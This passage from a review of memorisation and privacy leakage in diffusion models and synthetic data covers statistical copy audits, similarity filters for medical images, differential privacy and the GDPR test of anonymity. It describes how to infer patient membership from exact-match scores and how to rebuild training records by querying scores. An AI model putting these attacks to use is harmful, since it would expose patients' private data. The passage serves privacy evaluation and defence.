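An image that scores at or below seven of the 300 controls gets a p-value of 8/301, or 0.027.

If each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, testing 61 images that the model had not memorised would produce about three false alarms. The researchers therefore controlled the false-discovery rate, which is the expected share of false alarms among the images selected. The standard Benjamini–Hochberg procedure sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the highest rank $k$ at which the p-value is no more than $0.05k/61$. It selects the images at ranks 1 to $k$, which the researchers call "certified".

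The procedure certified 36 of the 61 images. At rank 36 the limit is 0.0295, so an image with a p-value of 0.027 passes. The corresponding similarity cut-off was 0.179, far below 0.5. The 5% limit applies to the list as a whole, so a patient whose scan appeared on such a list could not be 95% sure that the scan had been copied.

### The audit and the 0.5 rule

MemBench's own rule flags an image if any generated version scores above 0.5 against its source, a cut-off taken from the Somepalli study. The rule flagged 39 of the 61 images, and the audit flagged 36. Both methods flagged 30 of the same images, the rule alone flagged nine, and the audit alone flagged six.

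Most of the difference arises because the rule uses a maximum and the procedure uses a median. One close copy is enough to trigger the rule, while the median is high only when the model reproduces the image in at least half of its attempts. When Majhi and Bagchi calibrated the maximum against the controls, using 12 generated images for every suspect and control, the procedure certified about 46 images, including about seven of the nine that only the rule had found. Most of those nine were therefore probably real but occasional copies.

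The 0.5 rule also produced few false alarms, with only one of 2,365 images generated from control captions scoring above 0.5 against its source. That rate applies only to comparing an image with one known source. Chance matches are more likely in a search of millions of training images, like the Somepalli group's.

The 25 images that the median audit did not certify had a typical similarity of 0.076, compared with 0.057 for the controls and 0.455 for the certified images. As a group they scored higher than the controls, so some may be faint or rare copies that the audit missed.

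### Choosing the wrong controls

Comparing an image's similarity score with the scores of random images can produce false positives. Majhi and Bagchi tried this test on their 2,365 controls, which the model had not memorised, and it certified 596 of them as memorised.

The error arises because a caption describes its image. If a caption reads "red sofa in a white room", a generated picture of a red sofa will resemble the original photograph more than it resembles random pictures of dogs or cars, even if the model has memorised nothing. As a result, 38% of the controls had p-values below 0.05, when a fair comparison would have produced about 5%. The right comparison is with how closely images generated from other captions resemble their own sources, since those pairs also share a subject.

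A hospital would make the same mistake if it generated a chest X-ray from one patient's report mentioning fluid around the lungs, then compared it with random chest X-rays. The generated scan would look most like other scans with fluid, including that patient's. A fairer control would be to generate scans from the reports of patients outside the training set and measure how closely each one resembles that patient's real scan.

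Majhi and Bagchi found a less obvious error in estimating the spread of the control scores. To imitate a suspect with 21 generated images, they drew 21 scores at random from a pool covering many captions and took their median. Medians drawn this way had a standard deviation of 0.016, compared with 0.050 when the images behind each median all came from a single caption. Some captions consistently produce images closer to their source than others do, and mixing captions averages out this difference. With the mixed pool, the audit certified 47 images instead of 36.

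### Scoring methods that reduce copying

Calibration also changes how effective mitigations appear to be. These methods reduce copying without retraining the model. Some add random words or numbers to the prompt. Others adjust the prompt's numerical representation to weaken its influence, or change the attention weights on different words.

Hong and colleagues tested these methods on all 3,000 prompts. Without mitigation, 45.1% of the generated images scored above 0.5 against a memorised source. Every method lowered this share, but also reduced image quality and how well the images matched their prompts. Adjusting the prompt gave the best trade-off and did not affect ordinary prompts, but bringing the share close to zero made the images match the trigger prompts considerably less well.

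Majhi and Bagchi repeated their audit under each mitigation, generating new controls with the same mitigation in place.

| Mitigation | Images flagged by the 0.5 rule, of 61 | Images certified by the audit, of 61 | Generated images above 0.5, of 1,811 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39 | 36 | 447 |
| Random words added | 22 | 11 | 171 |
| Random numbers added | 22 | 10 | 181 |
| Prompt adjusted, benchmark's setting | 21 | 0 | 73 |
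| Prompt adjusted, stronger setting | 9 | 0 | 21 |
| Attention changed | 17 | 6 | 114 |

Adjusting the prompt at the benchmark's setting roughly halves the number of copied images under the 0.5 rule and reduces it to zero under the audit. Losing certification does not by itself prove that copying fell, so the researchers also compared the scores directly. The typical similarity of each of the 36 certified images fell under every mitigation, while the controls' similarity barely changed.

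The audit's zero is still a poor basis for a privacy claim. It means the model no longer usually reproduces any of the images, but 73 of the generated images still scored above 0.5. One recognisable copy exposes a patient, however many other attempts fail. For a hospital, the count of flagged images is therefore more relevant than the median audit, although it lacks an error rate. Majhi and Bagchi suggest a calibrated maximum for counting occasional copies.

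### What the tests need

Both methods require the training images, which outside researchers may not have. The single-image audit also needs a list of images suspected of being memorised. For Stable Diffusion, that list was the 61 images that others had already found and that were still online, so the audit cannot estimate how many images the model memorised in total.

A hospital could test all of its own training scans, but testing more scans makes a rare copy harder to certify. The smallest possible p-value with $N$ controls is $1/(N+1)$. If a hospital tested 10,000 scans and the model had copied only one, that scan would need a p-value of 0.05/10,000, or 0.000005, which requires about 200,000 controls. If the model had copied 100 scans, about 2,000 controls could be enough. Generating more images for each control doesn't lower the minimum p-value. The Stable Diffusion audit certified about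 as many images with two generated images per suspect and control as with 12.

The control images also have to be comparable to the training images suspected of being copied. Stable Diffusion has no random split, so for the model-wide test Majhi and Bagchi used training images that the model had not memorised as the held-out set. When they ran the swap test on images from ordinary prompts, most statistics showed no difference, but Meehan and colleagues' score did. The memorised images and the controls were therefore not fully interchangeable, which makes the model-wide result for Stable Diffusion less secure than the CIFAR-10 results.

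The audit can also miss a copy if the suspect is only one of several versions of an image. On Stable Diffusion 2, the audit compared generated images with the one source that matched each prompt's caption and certified none of 164 images. Yet 1,184 of the 1,576 generated images scored above 0.5 against some image on the list. The model was reproducing templates like those Webster found, such as one room photographed with many different floors, and the caption matches had picked out the wrong version. Similarly, an audit of a hospital collection could miss a copy of a patient's second scan if it compares the generated scan only with the first.

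### Whether the training image caused the output

A small p-value shows that a model's outputs resemble its training images more than chance allows, but not what the model would have produced if a particular image had been missing from its training data. Dai and Gifford (2026) studied that question in *Outputs of generative diffusion models are often unattributable*.

The direct approach is to remove one image, retrain the model, and generate again from the same starting noise. Doing this for every image takes too much computation, so Dai and Gifford built models from several separately trained parts and averaged the parts' predictions. They trained half of the parts on each image, using a different combination for every image. With four parts, there are six ways to choose two, enough for six images. Switching off parts 1 and 2 removes the image assigned to that pair. Every other image has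 a different combination, so at least one of the remaining parts was trained on it. With 20 parts, there are 184,756 combinations.

For each generated image, one study removed every training image in turn and recorded the largest change in the output, which it calls the counterfactual radius. The study used 24 models trained on between 256 and 162,770 images from seven collections. The radius shrank as the training set grew, including when all the pictures of one person or all the works of one artist were removed together. The study also trained 1,282 separate models on handwritten digits, leaving out one image at a time, and found the same trend, though only for sets of 256 and 1,024 images.

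A small change is different from no change. In a test with black-and-white digits, only 14 of 3,731 generated images stayed identical whichever training image the researchers removed. *What If This Source Had Never Been Used?* (2026) also notes that switching off parts leaves a smaller model than retraining would. Losing parts could itself change the output and make the measured radius too large. However, an average of parts that have each seen only some of the data may copy less than a single model trained on everything.

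The researchers then applied their method to nearest-neighbour matching. They linked each generated image to its closest training image, removed that image (or everything by the same person or artist), and generated again. If the new output still had the same nearest neighbour, the removed image could not have been the cause. Some outputs change for unrelated reasons, so they adjusted for how often the match survived when they removed something else:

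$$\text{false attribution rate} = \frac{p_1}{p_2},$$

where $p_1$ is the chance that the match survives removal of the matched image and $p_2$ is the chance that it survives removal of a random other one. If the match survived 60% of the time in the first case and 90% in the second, about two-thirds of the matches would be false. The rate rose as the training sets grew. For a model trained on 50,000 artworks, the closest match to one generated landscape was a painting by Thomas Jones, and removing all his work left the image largely unchanged.

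This is a reason not to treat the nearest neighbour as the source, but it doesn't undermine copy checks that use a strict threshold. Dai and Gifford matched every generated image to something, however distant, while a copy check flags only the closest pairs. They also caution that their results describe models on average, and that even very large models occasionally produce near-identical copies.

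An output can resemble a training image without depending on it. A synthetic X-ray of a healthy chest may look like one patient's because many healthy chests look alike, and the model would have produced it without that patient's scan. If the training set contains several identical scans of a patient, deleting one may not change the output, even if the output shows that patient. Only removing all of that patient's scans would reveal the dependence.

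An output can also depend on a training image that it doesn't resemble. If only one patient in the training set had a particular implant, the model might learn the implant from that scan and draw it in an otherwise invented chest. A nearest-neighbour check could fail to flag the output, even though training without that scan would have changed it. But someone who recognises a patient in a published scan does so by resemblance, and the harm is the same whether or not the patient's own scan caused that resemblance.

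## What can still leak from a dataset that passes the check

A hospital can use the nearest-neighbour check as a filter, deleting every synthetic image that scores above a threshold and releasing the rest. Whether this protects patients depends on what the score measures and what else an outsider can obtain.

### A filter for skin-lesion photographs

Kumarasinghe, Bui and Ghanbarzadeh (2026), in *Evaluating Synthetic Skin Lesion Images for Classifier Training*, built a filter of this kind for close-up photographs of skin lesions. They trained diffusion models on 8,012 real photographs and generated 275,472 synthetic ones. They scored each synthetic image by its highest cosine similarity to any training photograph, using embeddings from DINOv2, a general-purpose image network. The filter removes every image whose score reaches a threshold. They used it to choose images for training classifiers,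 but published all the synthetic images unfiltered, with their scores. A hospital with private photographs would have to filter before publishing.

The group had no labelled copies, so it calibrated the threshold on pairs of real photographs. Doctors had photographed some lesions more than once, and two photographs of one lesion are a rough stand-in for a copy and its source. Among the real training images, 117,751 pairs scored at least 0.90, and 776 of them showed the same lesion.

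| Threshold | Flagged real pairs that show the same lesion | Same-lesion pairs that the threshold flags | Synthetic images removed | Classifier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.7% | 100% | 36,929 | 0.586 |
| 0.93 | 4.5% | 55.0% | 7,666 | 0.587 |
| 0.97 | 96.2% | 9.9% | 7 | 0.584 |
| 0.99 | 100% | 0.8% | 0 | 0.584 |

The third column overstates the filter's performance, because the group did not count same-lesion pairs that scored below 0.90. Even so, no threshold both catches the true matches and spares ordinary lookalikes. At 0.97, nearly every flagged pair is a true match, but the filter misses nine in ten true matches. At 0.90, it mostly removes ordinary lookalikes, since a real photograph from outside the training set scores 0.885 on average against its nearest training image.

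The classifier score, which measures usefulness, combines precision and recall over seven lesion types and gives more weight to missed lesions than to false alarms. Each classifier trained on the 8,012 real photographs plus 8,012 synthetic ones, and tightening the filter made no measurable difference to the score. This was partly because the pool held 34 times as many images as a classifier needed, so removing 13% of it left plenty of substitutes. The group tested the range of thresholds on only one type of classifier.

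Kumarasinghe and colleagues also validated the score by replacing between 1% and 25% of a synthetic set with real training photographs. The AUC was 1.0 for exact copies, as it must be when the two embeddings are identical. It was 0.996 for noisy copies, but they added the noise to the embeddings, not the pictures, so the test provides little evidence about whether the score would detect a copy that the model has cropped or recoloured.

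### Why an average can hide copies

To summarise a whole dataset, the group subtracts the average of these similarities from 1:

$$\text{score} = 1 - \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{x\in S}\max_{y\in R}\cos\big(f(x),f(y)\big).$$

Here $S$ is the synthetic set, $R$ is the set of real training images and $f$ gives the embedding. A higher score means the synthetic images are farther from the training set on average.

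Suppose a hospital generates 1,000 scans, each with a similarity of 0.60 to its nearest training scan. The score, which is one minus the average similarity, is 0.400. If exact copies of patients' scans replace ten of the generated scans, the average similarity rises to (990 × 0.60 + 10 × 1.00)/1,000, or 0.604, and the score drops to 0.396. The score would drop by the same amount if every scan's similarity rose by 0.004, which would harm nobody. In the group's own test, 80 exact copies among 8,012 images lowered the score by 0.0013.

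The average can even rank datasets in the wrong order. Images drawn at random from the skin-lesion pool scored 0.164, the safest result in the study, while a set filtered at 0.90 scored 0.144. But the filtered set had no images with a similarity of 0.90 or more, while the random sets had about 34 each at 0.95 or more. One random set included the closest image in the pool, at 0.981. Kumarasinghe and colleagues acknowledge that the risk lies in the closest images, and they also report counts above fixed similarities. A hospital that publishes only the average leaves out the figures that matter most to the affected patients.

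### Eye photographs and a crowd of lookalikes

A fixed threshold also ignores how many real people an image resembles. In *Ensuring data protection for eye images*, Uschmann, Spreckelsen and Festag (2026) designed a release filter that takes this number into account. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on 2,000 photographs of the outer eye from a collection covering 704 university students. Iris patterns can identify people, so the model stays inside the hospital and users receive only images that pass the filter.

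Their rule, the "Cone of Privacy", resembles Carlini and colleagues' distance ratio. Let $d_1$ be the distance from a synthetic eye to its nearest real one and $d_l$ the distance to the $l$-th nearest. The image passes if

$$d_l \le (1+r)\,d_1.$$

With the group's settings of $l=60$ and $r=0.17$, a synthetic eye at distance 0.20 from its nearest neighbour passes if the 60th-nearest real eye is no farther than 0.234. Then about 60 real eyes, belonging to at least 30 people, are almost equally good matches, so nobody can single one out as the source. If the 60th-nearest is at 0.30, the filter rejects the image.

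The group chose the filter's settings using rotated, flipped and cropped copies of the real photographs, and the filter caught more than 97% of these copies. It then rejected 1,348 of 2,000 synthetic eye images, or 67%. The images that passed seem considerably less realistic. Their FID, a quality score for which lower is better, was 82.6, compared with 51.3 for the rejected images. Part of that gap may arise because FID tends to be higher for smaller sets, and only 652 images passed.

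It is unknown how many of the 1,348 were real threats. The group did not run the filter on real eyes from people outside the collection, which would have shown how often it rejects someone new. The rule also depends on the embedding, which comes from a network trained on everyday photographs. If that network captures little iris texture, the embedding may place 60 eyes close together that an iris scanner could tell apart. In a small study, 24 optometry students picked out the closest real eye no better than chance, which Uschmann and colleagues take as a sign that distances in the embedding may not match what people see.

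### Tests that a dataset can pass while exposing people

Companies that sell synthetic data often run a pass-or-fail test on the whole dataset. The best-known version uses the distance to closest record, or DCR, where a record is usually a row in a table. The tester measures how far each synthetic record is from its nearest training record, does the same for held-out records, and compares the 5th percentiles:

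$$Q_{5\%}(\text{synthetic}\to\text{training}) \;\ge\; Q_{5\%}(\text{held-out}\to\text{training}).$$

A dataset passes if the inequality holds. Vendors often add a count of exact matches and the ratio of the nearest distance to the second nearest. In *The Inadequacy of Similarity-based Privacy Metrics*, Ganev and De Cristofaro (2023) reviewed twelve vendors and found that almost all advertised compliance with privacy law. Five relied on similarity measures or filters without offering differential privacy.

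The same paper gives examples of harmful datasets that pass. If a vendor releases the held-out records as "synthetic" data, the two sets of distances are identical and the dataset passes every test, although the vendor has published half of its private data. A dataset also passes if it contains slightly altered versions of all the most unusual training records, mixed with a very large number of copies of one common value.

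A check that compares the 5th percentile of nearest-neighbour distances can miss copies because the percentile doesn't depend on how small the distances below it are. Suppose 400 of 10,000 synthetic scans are copies, each of a different patient's scan, and the other 9,600 lie somewhat farther from the training set than held-out scans do. The 5th percentile is the distance of the 500th closest scan, which is not a copy, so the check can pass with 400 patients exposed.

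### What exact scores give away

Ganev and De Cristofaro then attacked the tests directly. Their attacker could generate data from one trained model, add or remove records in a synthetic dataset, and see the test scores whenever the dataset passed. Several vendors give customers all of these abilities. The attacker had no training data or similar data and did not know the type of model.

An attacker can find out whether a known person was in the training set with two queries. They submit a synthetic dataset and note the share of exact matches, then add the person's record and submit it again. If the share changes as it would with one more match, the person was in the training set. This attack had an AUC of 1.00 against all five generators in the study and took less than a second. Three established membership attacks, which use only synthetic data and train hundreds of extra models, had AUCs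 between 0.51 and 0.95 and took one hour to five days.

The attacker can also recover records they have never seen. The scores describe a whole dataset, but the attacker can work out one record's distance by submitting it with 100 copies of another record whose distance they already know. They then change the first record one column at a time, keep any change that reduces the distance, and stop when the distance reaches zero. With up to 5,000 queries to one model, this method recovered between 78% and 100% of the most unusual training records across the datasets tested.

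One of those datasets was MNIST, a collection of small handwritten digits. Generating digits and checking for exact matches recovered none of the unusual ones. The column-by-column search recovered between 80% and 99% of them, depending on the generator. The unusual digits therefore leaked through the scores, even though the generators never copied them.

Filters can leak in a similar way. *Holdout-Based Fidelity and Privacy Assessment of Mixed-Type Synthetic Data* (2021) points out that if a vendor deletes every exact match, a record's absence from a large enough synthetic dataset reveals that it was in the training data. Ganev and De Cristofaro demonstrated this with records made of two numbers. After filtering 100,000 synthetic datasets, they saw a hole around each isolated training record, a pattern they call "Swiss cheese". The method does not scale to records with many values unless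 the attacker targets a particular record.

### Attacks that need only the synthetic data

A vendor could respond to these attacks by keeping the scores secret. In *The DCR Delusion*, Yao, Krčo and colleagues (2025) tested whether the synthetic data alone still leaks information. They used census and bank records and began with three older types of generator. For each of 100 unusual people per set-up, the attacker trained 1,000 extra generators on similar data, half of them with that person's record included, and learned how the record changes the output.

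In seven of the nine set-ups, every synthetic dataset passed all three similarity tests, yet the attacks still worked on many records, with AUCs above 0.8 for some. In the one set-up where a sizeable share of datasets (12%) failed, the attack did equally well on the datasets that passed and on the full collection, so passing made no difference to the risk.

People who were not unusual were also at risk. When Yao and colleagues attacked all 1,000 training records in one set-up, the AUC was at least 0.6 for 200 of them and at least 0.8 for 54. Every dataset in that set-up would have passed the DCR test at any percentile between 0 and 10.

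They repeated the exercise with two types of diffusion model for tables, training ten of each. All 20 synthetic datasets passed the DCR test. An attacker who saw only the data, and again had similar records for training extra models, identified more than 5% of the training records on most of the datasets with no false alarms. An attacker who had the model identified more than 20% on most of them. Each test used 200 training records and 200 others, so seeing no false alarms is compatible with a false positive rate of up to about 1.5%.

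The clearest case involved the only person in a US census extract whose native country was the Netherlands. Generators trained with that person's record produced at least one person from the Netherlands in 92% of cases, and generators trained without it never did. The attack's AUC was 0.94. No synthetic record had to resemble the real person, because one value was enough, and one value has little effect on a distance summed over 15 columns.

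### Which results carry over to images

Almost all of this evidence comes from tabular data, but the criticism of the tests also applies to images, because an average or a 5th percentile hides a few copied scans just as it hides a few copied rows.

The two-query attack also works here. If a platform reports the number of exact matches or the highest similarity in a dataset, an attacker who holds a patient's scan can add it to the dataset and see whether the figure changes. An employer or insurer with an old X-ray could use this to learn that the patient was in a hospital's tuberculosis collection.

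Rebuilding an unseen scan would probably be much harder, though none of the experiments tested the attack on scans. An MNIST digit has 784 pixels, most of them black or white, while a CT slice of 512 by 512 pixels has 262,144, each with many possible values. An attacker who sees embedding similarities instead of exact pixel distances could also reconstruct an image that matches the patient's embedding but doesn't look like the scan.

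The medical evidence is mixed on whether a single unusual value can leak, which for images would mean something like a rare implant appearing in an otherwise invented chest. In the audit by Dombrowski and Kainz, a mark on a single X-ray never appeared on a new patient. But when they put the same mark on 20 X-rays from a rare disease class, the model generated 38 images with the mark, and only 22 of them reproduced a training X-ray. The other 16 were blurry, but a patient with many scans and one distinctive implant could be exposed in this way, and a copy check is not designed to flag such images.

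Attacks that use only the synthetic images remain the least certain of these risks. Attacks on older table generators count how many synthetic rows share several values with the target, but images have no columns that are as easy to match. An attacker with a fixed set of synthetic scans has to use similarity to judge whether a real scan was in the training data, and similarity is weak evidence when ordinary patients' scans look alike.

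### Releasing the model instead of the data

A hospital that releases a filtered dataset has at least checked every image it publishes. If it releases the model, it has checked only a sample of the images the model can generate, and recipients can keep generating more until a rare copy appears.

Dombrowski and Kainz trained a model on 7,001 X-rays, one of them marked. The model never reproduced the marked X-ray in about 30,000 images, although a model that drew on every training image equally would have done so about four times. They then added noise to the marked X-ray and had the model remove it. The model still returned the marked X-ray when the noise was 72% of the way along the schedule, slightly further than for a model trained on 3,500 X-rays, which did produce a copy. They conclude that finding no copies is not enough to show that a model cannot make them. The noise level at which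 a model still returns the marked X-ray is only a rough guide to copying, because it rose between their two smallest training sets while copying fell sharply.

Recipients of a model can also choose its prompts. The same audit tested a model trained on X-rays paired with written reports. The researchers attached a mark to 20 X-rays with unusual reports, then prompted the model with those reports. The mark appeared in 195 generated images, 180 of which reproduced a training X-ray. When they attached the mark to X-rays with a common report, it never appeared. They advise against training on patient names or unusual phrases from reports.

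Finally, anyone who has the model can still try the denoising attack that Carlini and colleagues used to identify most of their training images, no matter what the hospital has deleted from the synthetic dataset.

| What the hospital releases | What a recipient can do | What a copy check before release covers |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed, filtered dataset | Search it for known patients and test whether it reflects their data | Every published image |
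| The same dataset with a service that returns exact scores | Also submit altered datasets and compare the scores | Every published image, but the scores add a new leak |
| Filtered images on request | Generate without limit, choose prompts and notice which images never arrive | Every image, as long as the filter works |
| The model itself | Also measure its errors on any scan and remove the filter | A sample of what it can generate |

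Uschmann and colleagues' system belongs in the third row. They keep the model in-house and so control the filter, though a patient user could learn something from persistent refusals.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy approaches the problem from the other end, by limiting what training can take from any one record. Let $A$ be a training procedure that involves randomness, and let $D$ and $D'$ be two training sets that are identical except for one person's data. The procedure satisfies $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-differential privacy if, for every such pair and every set of possible results $S$,

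$$\Pr[A(D)\in S] \;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[A(D')\in S] + \delta.$$

The result can be the trained model or anything made from it. $\varepsilon$, often called the privacy budget, limits how much more likely any result can become because one person's data was included, and $\delta$ is a small allowance for exceeding this limit.

Suppose an attacker believes there is a 1% chance that a patient's scan was in the training set. With $\delta$ at zero, the inequality caps how confident they can become, however closely they study the model. It also caps the share of training images that any membership attack can identify at a given false positive rate.

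| $\varepsilon$ | $e^{\varepsilon}$ | Highest belief the attacker can reach, starting from 1% | Most training images identifiable at a 1% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.1% | 1.1% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 2.7% | 2.7% |
| 4 | 54.6 | 36% | 55% |
| 10 | 22,026 | 99.6% | 100% |

At $\varepsilon = 1$ the attacker learns little. At $\varepsilon = 10$ the guarantee rules out almost nothing, although the actual leak may be far smaller than it allows. The table can also be read in reverse, to get a lower bound on $\varepsilon$ from an attack's success rate. Carlini and colleagues' attack identified 71% of training images at a 1% false positive rate, so the training procedure could not have satisfied the inequality with $\varepsilon$ below about 4.3.

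For hospitals, the strength of a privacy guarantee depends on what counts as one person's data, and many projects treat each image as a separate record. If a patient has five scans and the differential privacy guarantee covers single scans at $\varepsilon = 1$, the guarantee for the patient is only $\varepsilon = 5$. The patient's data can then change the probability of an output by a factor of up to $e^5$, or about 148.

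The differential privacy guarantee applies to the training procedure, so it covers images not yet generated and attacks not yet invented. Recipients can generate as many images as they like without weakening it. A copy check tests only some of one trained model's outputs, and its result depends on the batch and the detector. But differential privacy does not rule out an image resembling a patient by chance, which only a comparison with the real scans would find.

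Ganev and De Cristofaro found that differentially private training did not stop their attack when the platform also published exact similarity scores, because those scores are computed from the training data without added noise. A vendor could add noise to the scores too, but each test would then use up part of the privacy budget, so the vendor could not offer unlimited synthetic data.

### Private training in practice

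DP-SGD, the usual method for making training private, limits how much any one image can change the network at each step, then adds random noise to the combined change. Diffusion models have trained poorly with it. In a 2023 study, Carlini and colleagues tried it on CIFAR-10, and training failed even with a very weak privacy guarantee.

Results have improved since then, mostly on small images. Later in 2023, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues showed that it helps to start from a model trained on public photographs and use private training only for the sensitive images. On tissue images of 32 by 32 pixels, classifiers trained on their synthetic data were 91.1% accurate, compared with 96.5% for the best classifiers trained on real data.

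High-resolution scans remain difficult for private training. In September 2026, Dombrowski and Kainz wrote that private training substantially degrades image quality and cannot scale to high resolution, and that private fine-tuning usually degrades images severely. Uschmann and colleagues wrote that DP-SGD offers usefulness or privacy but no fine control between them. Both groups were summarising earlier work to explain why they chose another approach, and neither trained a private model for comparison.

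### The case for checking anyway

Defenders of the copy check can argue that it takes little compute. A nearest-neighbour search takes milliseconds per finished image, whereas Yao and colleagues needed 1,000 extra generators to attack a single record. Most hospitals couldn't do that if each generator were an image model that takes days to train. The search also doesn't change the model, so the images that pass are as sharp as before.

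The check also finds real failures. A similarity search exposed the copying of patient scans that Dar and colleagues reported in models trained in an ordinary way. Yao and colleagues accept that distance measures can detect the most severe violations, such as a dataset made up mostly of copies. For images, these violations also take no skill to exploit, since anyone who opens the file sees the patient's scan.

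A hospital can avoid some of the attacks by publishing a fixed dataset, keeping the exact scores private and refusing to test datasets that users have altered. Ganev and De Cristofaro argue that vendors cannot easily do this, because customers want to see evidence of privacy and often run the software on their own machines. That objection is strong for a commercial platform but much weaker for a hospital that releases one dataset once.

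The disagreement is about what passing the check establishes. The check is useful for finding and removing copies before release, and no comparable method takes as little computation. But the attacks disprove some vendors' stronger claim that data which passes is "truly anonymous".

### The legal test of anonymity

European law sets a standard closer to the attackers' view. The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, does not apply to anonymous data. Recital 26 says that deciding whether a person is identifiable means considering "all the means reasonably likely to be used" to identify them, by the organisation that holds the data or by anyone else. Which means are reasonably likely depends on factors including cost, time and available technology. Singling out a patient can be enough, even without a name.

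Under earlier guidance from EU regulators, anonymity depends on whether someone can single out an individual, link records about the same individual, or infer information about them. Ganev and De Cristofaro argue that their reconstruction attack makes at least the first two possible, so data from such a platform cannot count as anonymous under the GDPR.

In December 2024, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, applied the test to AI models in Opinion 28/2024. It concluded that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous. To claim anonymity, the developer must show that it is very unlikely that someone could extract personal data about the training subjects from the model, or obtain such data by querying it, even by accident, taking account of all the means reasonably likely to be used. The Board expects regulators to assess the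 evidence case by case, including tests against membership inference, reconstruction and the repetition of training data. It also treats a model on the open internet differently from one that only a company's employees can use.

The opinion concerns models, but a synthetic dataset has to meet the same standard in Recital 26. Uschmann and colleagues cite a ruling by the EU's Court of Justice, Case C-413/23 P, for the principle that whether data is personal depends on the means of re-identification reasonably available to the party concerned. A synthetic scan might therefore be anonymous for a research group that has no other patient records, but personal data for the hospital that holds the originals. Anyone can access a dataset on a public website, so the hospital has to consider people who already have a patient's X-ray.

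A similarity check provides evidence on part of this test. It most directly detects repeated training images, and a detector trained to recognise people can also give some evidence on whether a synthetic scan can be linked to a patient. The check gives little information about inference, such as learning from the synthetic data that a known patient was in the training set, and none about what a recipient could do with the model. In their 2026 guideline for European health data authorities, Brinkmann and colleagues ask for similarity measures with criteria fixed in advance. A hospital relying on these measures would still need to report how often its detector misses planted copies, how well a membership attack does on its most unusual patients, and exactly what it gives recipients.
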